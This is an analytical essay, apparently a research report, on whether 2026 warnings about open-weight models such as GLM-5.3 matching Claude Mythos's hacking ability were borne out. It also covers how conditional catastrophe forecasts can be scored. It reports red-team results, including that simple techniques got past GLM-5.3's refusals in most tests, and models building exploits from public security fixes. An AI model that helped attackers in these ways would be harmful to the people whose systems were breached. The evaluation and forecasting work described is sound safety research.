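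AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. It graded each task by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

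AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro was thus more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test, so AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

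The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI gave these results less weight than those from the 70 tasks because it had only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

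The open models were cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The lower price would not help with a step the model can't do at all, but it would help a criminal who wants to try the same simple attack on thousands of companies.

CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 that month. It judged the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, from February, and significantly below that of the strongest American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when a request didn't sound malicious, it never refused to build an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in).

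Some people thought GLM-5.2 was already dangerous. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run long hacking tasks in private, while most defenders were denied access to Mythos. He expected a black market in access to open models. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos in narrow tests of finding flaws, but the April warnings were mostly about a different skill.

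### The level that Mythos set

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but how much better it was at finding them is less certain.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain the confusion. The version that Anthropic shared with its partners in April was much stronger.

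AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also called the model a step up. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that by May the institute had tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The same version finished a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

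The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing gave its members up to $100 million worth of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools the maintainers had used before.

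"As capable as Mythos" could therefore mean as capable at finding flaws, at exploiting them, or at attacking a whole network without help. Mowshowitz's warning was explicitly about exploits, while Anthropic's and Wiblin's were broader.

### Two weeks with the weights held back

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, until 28 August, because of the model's hacking ability. During the delay, the company gave selected security partners access and worked on the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

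That ability was greater than Z.ai had planned, but Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how far the skill extended from finding flaws to exploiting them. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai reported the largest gains in exploitation.

Z.ai's safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, so the screening and monitoring would protect only Z.ai's online service.

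GLM-5.3's refusals were also weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but never those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits what government testers had seen with GLM-5.2.

The two-week delay gave defenders some time, but very little for organisations that take months to install updates. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

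### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos?

One report, published four days after the announcement, was headlined *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Lambert agreed, writing in the autumn that "by all measures" GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold.

By one measure, an open model came close to the cyberattack level. That measure, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how much control the model can gain with each.

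| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score (percent) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |

Z.ai published the score for GLM-5.3, and NIST published the one for Kimi K3. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was 24.4 percent, three points higher than CAISI's. If Z.ai's test favoured GLM-5.3 to a similar degree, a score of about 48 to 51 would be a fairer comparison, which is still well above GPT-5.5's score but below Mythos Preview's.

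Other testers also found a large jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind the leading closed ones. In a similar Irregular test included in Epoch AI's June review, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs. GLM-5.3 never finished ten of its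 13 scenarios, so if the scenarios were the same and each got the same number of runs, it completed at most 23 percent of its runs, and possibly far fewer.

"By all measures" was therefore too strong. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but there is no good evidence that it was as close at attacking a whole network.

### Six to seven months behind, or level with April?

Epoch AI's index seems to contradict Lambert. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the index, but only matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from 28 August, those were the models available between 28 January and 28 February, such as Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not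 reached the Mythos level.

The answer changes if the lag is counted back from a later date. Between 7 October and 7 November, six to seven months after 7 April, a model level with Mythos Preview would be six to seven months behind, even though it was less than five months behind when it came out. *How far behind are open models?* describes a related problem, which is that the same measured lag can be assigned either to the date when the closed model reached a level or to the date when the open one caught up.

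Even if the count starts in August, Lambert and Epoch AI may disagree less than it seems, because closed models improved abruptly in April rather than at a steady pace. An open model that beat every closed model of February but fell just short of Mythos Preview would have a lag of six to seven months, the age of the last closed models it had caught up with, even though it was almost as good as a model less than five months old. A model that barely matched Opus 4.6 would have the same lag. The exploit scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was much nearer to Mythos than to Opus 4.6.

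The index also combines several skills, so a model that writes excellent exploits but loses track during a long attack will rank below Mythos Preview overall, even though it gives criminals most of what Mowshowitz was worried about.

Anthropic, which had issued one of the warnings, considered the warning's condition met. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models, and that "those models have now arrived". They arrived less than five months after Anthropic said in April that they would not take long.

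The condition in warnings about exploits was so nearly met that the people who gave those warnings could hardly use the remaining gap of a few points as an excuse. It is less clear whether the condition was nearly met for warnings about everything Mythos could do.

### Firefox, and the disclosures of October

Researchers soon showed that GLM-5.3 could attack widely used software. Companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on the computer of someone who merely visited a web page.

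Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. They reported one of the flaws to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

This is strong evidence of what the model could do, but not of harm, since nobody attacked a real user. Ament and colleagues did not say whether open models would help attackers more than defenders. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, and that an exploit is only one part of an attack.

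In the same weeks, so many people disclosed critical flaws in popular software that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert cited PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that security emergency responders were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

A disclosure means that someone has found and reported a flaw, often so that the software's makers can fix it, not that an attack has taken place. More disclosures can make software safer in the long run, but the Firefox results suggest that they also give attackers more flaws to exploit until users install the updates.

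On 3 November, British officials were still seeing many more flaws without a matching rise in attacks. The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

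### The attacks that the NCSC reported

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security companies had built these programs to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined the programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run online.

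The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the hacking tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The difference was that AI worked faster, searched more thoroughly, cost little and did not get tired. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. These effects are serious for the organisations involved, but far less severe than the failure of a country's power, water or payment systems.

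The rise in attacks also doesn't quite match the April warnings. Mowshowitz had feared a flood of exploits for unknown flaws, but the attackers mostly used known weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. A model considerably weaker than Mythos can exploit those, so the rise might have happened even if GLM-5.3 had never been published.

### Which harm came from open models?

The rise began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3, but that model may not have caused it. Attackers also had Kimi K3 and other open models, illegal access to closed ones, and better software for running all of them. Few of the known incidents can be traced to an open model.

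| Incident | AI involved | Link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One hacker breaks into at least 14 companies, reported in June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | None, since both are closed |
| Breach at Hugging Face, summer 2026 | OpenAI's models | None in the attack, though Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August 2026 | Open-source AI agents | Possible, but open-source agent software can also run on a closed model |
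| Breach at the European Commission, October 2026 | Reportedly Artex, an attack program | Possible, for the same reason |
| Rise in attacks reported by the NCSC since September 2026 | Attack programs with open models or resold access | Yes for some, in unknown proportion |

The first case is the best documented, because investigators obtained the hacker's working files. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa with modest skills who gave the models vague instructions and let them do much of the technical work. He edited his CV on the hacked computer he used to launch his attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

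Uren argued that by then a similar hacker could do as well with an open model such as Qwen 3.6. If so, open models add to the harm by making such attacks cheaper and impossible for a developer to cut off. But the case shows that ordinary hacking did not depend on open weights. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its models have since improved, which would make open models relatively more useful to criminals.

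As with biology, the public record probably understates the role of open models in cyberattacks, because investigators can usually learn what someone did with a downloaded model only by obtaining the machines it ran on.

The evidence indicates that open models contributed to a rise in ordinary cybercrime in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't show how much they contributed or that they caused the whole rise.

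### "More or less fine"

A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert made the sceptics' boldest claim, writing that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that little seemed to have happened in the month or so since the release of GLM-5.3.

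A month was too short for a rise in attacks to show up in public reports. Attackers need time to build a new model into their tools, victims need time to notice, and agencies need time to compile reports. The NCSC later dated the rise to September, so it had probably begun before Lambert wrote, but the public did not hear about it until late November.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that AI was forcing on everyone who makes software. He said he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed a new era of instability in reasonable terms. He thought someone who already expected a difficult period might still call the result fine, but for anyone else the word "undersells" it.

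He kept the main part of his claim, that public infrastructure had not gone down. That was still true in early December, and it counts against predictions of a disaster soon after a model like Mythos became available to everyone.

The best reply is that circumstances in April and August differed. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through Project Glasswing before GLM-5.3 came out. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as everyone else. A fairly calm autumn after five months of repairs is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without those repairs.

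Lambert's essay from April supports this reply. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called the delay before open models catch up "a total blessing" and asked how much people could clean up during months of private access. He also acknowledged that cyberattacks might make it "morally grey" to publish models above some level of ability. His later claim was about a world without that delay.

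But the head start may have helped defenders less than the number of flaws suggests. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. If other tools could already find most of what Mythos found, as curl's developers thought, defenders gained little from having it early. That would also weaken the warning, because attackers would have gained less from an open release of Mythos in April.

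The people who gave the warnings could also use this reply to explain almost any quiet period, since defenders are always repairing something. The reply would be more convincing if they had said in April how many months of preparation would be enough to avoid a disaster.

In June, Epoch AI wrote that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster "to prevent a big increase in successful cyberattacks". That more modest forecast has held up better than predictions of disaster or predictions that things would be fine. By late November there were more attacks, though they mostly exploited old weaknesses.

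Whether defenders can keep up is still uncertain. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The leading closed models have also already advanced. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which AISI had planted no flaw. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match that result by the summer of 2027.

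## Can a conditional warning be scored?

By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had nearly met the condition in the April warnings about exploits, but nobody had shown that an open model met most of the conditions in the biological warnings. No catastrophe had occurred in either field. Whether this counts against the people who gave the warnings depends on what they meant by "if".

### What "if" commits a speaker to

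In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B does not, so it is true whenever A does not happen. On this reading, the warning "If anyone publishes a model above the threshold, a pandemic will follow" stays true for as long as nobody publishes such a model. The opposite prediction, "If anyone publishes a model above the threshold, everyone will be fine," stays true for just as long, so two people who made these predictions would both be right even if they knew nothing about models or viruses.

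Read as a plain "if, then" statement, a warning can be very likely to be true even if a release would probably not lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes the kind of model it describes this year, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. The warning is false only if someone publishes the model and no catastrophe follows, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9 percent. The warning is therefore 90.1 percent likely to be true.

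People who give warnings usually mean something closer to a conditional probability, which is the chance of harm in those cases where the condition holds:

P(harm, given release) = P(release and harm) ÷ P(release)

In the example, that is 0.001 ÷ 0.10, or 1 percent. If nobody publishes the model, the claim about harm after its release remains untested.

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out how to bet on a conditional claim. Suppose a ticket costs 20 cents and pays out as follows.

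| What happens | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes the model and catastrophe follows | $1 |
| Someone publishes the model and no catastrophe follows | Nothing |
| Nobody publishes the model | The 20 cents back |

The refund cancels the bet if the condition fails, and it makes the fair price equal to the conditional probability. If the price is q, the buyer's expected return is P(release and harm) × $1 plus P(no release) × q. The ticket is fair when this equals q, so q = P(release and harm) ÷ P(release). Someone who calls a release disastrous but wouldn't pay 20 cents for the ticket apparently thinks the chance of disaster is below 20 percent.

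A conditional warning can be scored by the same rule as a conditional bet, without any money at stake. It can turn out right or wrong, but it is void if its trigger never occurs.

### Ten warnings and three triggers

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts in 1950. In its usual form today, the Brier score is:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

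Suppose someone issues ten conditional warnings, each with a probability of harm, and a sceptic gives each a probability of 5 percent. The conditions for three of the warnings are then met.

| Warning | Warner's forecast | Did the trigger occur? | Did harm follow? | Warner's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | Yes | Yes | 0.09 | 0.9025 |
| 2 | 60 percent | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
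| 3 | 10 percent | Yes | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 4 to 10 | 60 percent each | No | Void | None | None |
| Average of the three | | | | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so the warner did better than the sceptic. If a scorer wrongly counted the seven void warnings as failures because no harm occurred, the warner's average would rise to 0.30 and the sceptic's would fall to 0.09, making the sceptic look like the better forecaster. If the scorer counted them as successes, because a plain "if, then" statement is true when its condition is false, the warner's average would be 0.16 and the sceptic's 0.72, but most of the warner's lead would come from the void warnings.

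With only three cases, the ranking depends on one event. If no harm had followed the first trigger, the warner would have scored 0.29 and the sceptic 0.0025.

Scoring only the triggered cases also lets people make wild claims about conditions they expect never to be met. A scorer can discourage this by asking how likely each trigger is, because that forecast gets a score in all ten cases. Someone who gave every trigger a 90 percent chance would average 0.57, while someone who said 30 percent would average 0.21.

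Nobody can calculate such a score for the catastrophe forecasts in the 22 public statements counted earlier, because none gave a numerical probability. A scorer could decide that Amodei's "substantial risk" meant 20 percent, but the result would partly measure the scorer's guess.

### Why rare harms are hard to score

Someone might claim that a release adds 0.1 percent a year to the chance of a pandemic, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for open models that significantly help amateurs. Each year without a pandemic would then lower the odds of that claim, relative to the claim of no added risk, by about 0.1 percent.

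| Claimed extra chance per year | Effect of one quiet year on the odds | Quiet years needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | × 0.999 | About 2,300 |
| 1 percent | × 0.99 | About 230 |
| 10 percent | × 0.9 | About 22 |
| 50 percent | × 0.5 | Between three and four |

A year without a catastrophe can therefore refute a prediction that a released model would probably cause one that year, but not an estimate that the chance was one in 1,000. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 30 million deaths would still be a very good reason to worry.

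Even a large epidemic might not show whether releasing a model added risk. Suppose people cause such an epidemic in 0.3 percent of years without the release and 0.4 percent with it. One epidemic would then favour the claim of added risk by only four to three. Evidence tracing the attack to the model would be much stronger.

The Brier score is a poor tool for events this rare. If one forecaster says 0.1 percent, another says 0.01 percent, and the event happens, their scores are almost the same (0.998 and 0.9998), although the first thought the event ten times as likely. Comparing the probabilities directly favours the first by ten to one, so a running total of these odds is a better measure.

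Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. They argue that the main difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI is that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible events, and so cannot assign them probabilities. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This should make warnings more specific, but a detailed scenario can still be very unlikely, and a year without a catastrophe is as weak a test of a detailed scenario as of a vague one.

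### Scoring the parts separately

A scorer can learn more by asking four questions about each warning: did a model reach the level, did it do so by the stated date, did harm follow, and how large was the harm? The table applies these questions to two warnings already described, Jeff Kaufman's from 2023 about biology and Rob Wiblin's from April 2026 about Claude Mythos.

| Question | Kaufman: public models will make biological attacks significantly easier | Wiblin: "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile hackers get Mythos |
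|---|---|---|
| Did a model reach the level? | Yes for expert-level written advice; not shown for easier attacks | Nearly, for writing exploits; not shown for attacks on whole networks |
| Was the date right? | Yes for written advice; "within a few years" may not be over for the rest | No date given |
| Did harm follow? | No known attack with an open model, but the condition may not have been met | AI-assisted attacks increased; the share due to open models is unknown |
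| How large was it? | He named no size | No catastrophe by early December; "disaster" is undefined |

Kaufman did best on the part of his warning that was easiest to check. He expected that within a few years "very good public models" could act as virology advisers, and less than two years later gpt-oss outscored typical experts on written questions. He did worse on another forecast in the same post, that OpenAI would more likely than not release GPT-5 in 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so his Brier score for that forecast is at least 0.25.

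His warning about an attack is much harder to score. He wrote that a troll or zealot would try one if models made it "easy enough". The warning is untested unless models have made an attack that easy. If they have, the lack of a known attack counts slightly against him, though he did not say when to expect one.

Wiblin's sentence is bolder because he said "would" rather than "could". Strictly, his condition has not been met, since he was talking about Mythos itself and nobody has published its weights. If GLM-5.3 is close enough to count, the result depends on how soon he expected the disaster. If he meant a 90 percent chance within three months of the release, that period ended in late November without a catastrophe, which cuts the odds of his claim tenfold relative to a claim of no added risk. If he meant 90 percent within a year, at a constant rate of risk, the 14 weeks to early December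 cut the odds by a little less than half.

Lambert wrote that people who issued such warnings had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction" about the harm current open-weight models would do. This overstates how testable the warnings were, since Wiblin gave neither a deadline nor a measure of disaster. Lambert later admitted that his own word, "fine", had the same defect.

Lambert also mentioned a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, in which hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He thought the industry was a poor guide to new harm from AI because of its long history of hacks. A scorer who defined disaster by money alone might have counted the suspected theft, but one who required power, water or payments to fail for the public would not have. The theft would be evidence about open models only if somebody showed that the thieves had used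 one.

### The experts who put numbers on "if"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that attached numbers to conditional claims. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

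Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had achieved particular results by early 2026, and for cases with safeguards.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 percent |
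| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders | 0.4 percent |

The median estimate was slightly lower for a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus than for one in which AI does well on a written test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. These are medians across a group, so each individual may have been consistent, but the result suggests that small differences between the conditional estimates mean little.

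The safeguards on AI models included a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is an estimate of the combined effect of closed weights, jailbreak protection and the screening of orders, so it doesn't show how much risk open weights add by themselves.

AI met one of the conditions within months of the survey. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists, which most participants had expected only after 2030. o3 is a closed model, but the open GLM-5.2 has since beaten its original score. The institute thought it likely that AI had also met a condition about long written answers on biological threats. The influenza condition looks much further off, because few novices finished the core tasks in the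 laboratory trial of mid-2025.

The forecasts of AI progress have therefore already proved wrong, by about five years in the virology case. The forecasts of risk can't be scored until the end of 2028, and even then the scores will barely distinguish between them. A year without such an epidemic would multiply by 0.988 the odds that the right figure is 1.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to cut the odds tenfold. A single epidemic, however, would favour the higher figure by five to one.

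### A forecast that did get a score

The institute later found a faster test. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the results of that laboratory trial to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The figures below are their median predictions of the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
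|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| 17 virology experts | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one result.

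Their survey also makes the earlier estimate of 1.5 percent look doubtful. By then, o3 had met the estimate's condition, so people who accepted the estimate should have put the risk at about 1.5 percent. The median was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier estimate with no condition. The respondents were a different group answering a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. Another possible reason for the lower figure is that experts who imagined AI beating top virologists had pictured a more advanced world in general. When a model passed the test years early, they may have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought.

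A conditional forecast can be ambiguous even when its condition is precise. "If AI passes this test, the risk is 1.5 percent" may mean that passing the test makes an epidemic more likely, or only that other dangerous things will also have happened by the time the test is passed. A warning about open weights needs the first, causal meaning, because developers are supposed to learn from it what publishing the model would change.

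Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Seeing the results and one another's forecasts also brought their estimates closer together.

The change was small partly because the trial measured only one step towards an epidemic. People who had predicted the trial well had similar views of the risk to everyone else. In the first survey, a quarter of all participants put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 percent or more. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such estimates, describes checking them against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and notes that groups of human experts diverge.

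Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of the risk. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices finished the tasks with AI and only 5 percent did without it, and to 1.3 percent if half of participants succeeded. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those predictions could be scored if someone repeated the trial.

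### Predictions about the first attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper sketches two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur.

Stephen Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that these thresholds came from definitions in some AI laws. He also thought people could predict that the danger would come mainly from biology, chemistry or hacking, and that the model would probably be either an open-weight one or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

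The nine predictions are about how an attack will happen, so they can be scored only if one occurs. A year without an attack makes them neither more nor less likely, while an attack would let a scorer check all nine at once. This makes them useful for learning from a disaster. Casper hoped the paper would help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards that could prevent a second or third. But scoring the predictions would not show whether people were right to expect an attack.

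Casper's remark about the model is also unlikely to prove false, because an attacker who uses AI will usually have either a downloadable model or a closed one whose safeguards failed, and almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack. A more useful forecast for the dispute over open weights would give the probability of each kind of model. Someone who gave an open model a 70 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the model was open and 0.49 if it was closed.

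The Belfer definition sets a threshold of 50 casualties, far below the mass death described in most warnings about open weights. The low threshold makes a qualifying attack more likely to happen soon enough to learn from, but such an attack could still be weak evidence that a pandemic will follow.

### Can an undated warning fail?

Critics complain that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, and they are right until its trigger occurs. On the cautious reading, 19 of the 22 public warnings were undated. Such a warning may still be reasonable. Even in a year when a dam holds, engineers can study the dam and the valley to judge whether the village would flood if it broke. Uplift trials provide similar evidence for warnings about AI.

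A missing deadline also matters after the trigger occurs, because someone who predicts disaster "eventually" can always say that not enough time has passed. Giving a yearly rate solves this without an end date, because each year without a disaster after the release then counts against the claim.

If a warning gives no deadline, scorers should not invent one. They can report that its timing has no score and still check whether models reached the capability level it specified. A vague level is a worse defect, because then nobody can tell when years without a catastrophe should start to count against the warning.

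### What if people heed the warning?

A warning can prevent the harm it describes. If a developer keeps a model closed because of it, the warning's condition isn't met. Under de Finetti's rule the bet is then called off, so the warning counts as neither right nor wrong, even if it averted a disaster.

A warning is harder to score when a release goes ahead after people have prepared for it, as the release of GLM-5.3 did after Project Glasswing. Forecasters can handle this by giving one figure with safeguards and another without, as the experts did in the influenza estimates. A scorer can then use the figure that matches what governments and companies did, though the other figure remains untested.

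Differences between organisations provide some evidence of whether preparation worked. The NCSC believes ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks, which suggests that most victims had not prepared. If unprepared hospitals and power companies had collapsed while prepared ones carried on, that would have supported both the warning and the claim that preparation had worked.

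Caution can also bias the cases that do get a score. Suppose developers build ten models above a threshold. Five would each carry a 20 percent chance of serious harm if published, and the other five would each carry a 2 percent chance. If testing works and developers publish only the safer five, the average risk per release will be 2 percent, compared with 11 percent if they had published all ten. A sceptic who cited the record of those releases as evidence that the tests were unnecessary would be overlooking that the tests had kept the riskier models out of it.

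If people who gave warnings claim that preparation prevented a disaster, they should be able to point to a forecast they made beforehand of what would happen with and without that preparation.

### Who chooses the threshold?

If the threshold is chosen after the event, a sceptic can set it low and say a model has already crossed it without causing harm, while a warner can set it high and say the warning has not yet been tested. If the threshold were Mythos's level of ability, both would have some evidence, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at writing exploits but not at long attacks.

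The verdicts on Kaufman and Wiblin have this weakness too, because they depend on interpretations of their words made after the models came out. Reporting separate results for exploits and for whole networks lets readers see how much the answer depends on the interpretation, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The Forecasting Research Institute largely avoided the problem by specifying in advance the test and the human experts a model would have to match. When o3 matched the top virologists, nobody had to argue about what "highly capable" meant, and the institute could report that its forecasters had expected this to happen later. Parry and colleagues likewise collected forecasts before participants knew the trial's outcome. Someone scoring old warnings can't do this, but can at least publish the scoring rules before starting, apply the same rules to sceptics, and ask people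 who don't know the speakers' names to classify the statements.

### What a warning must contain

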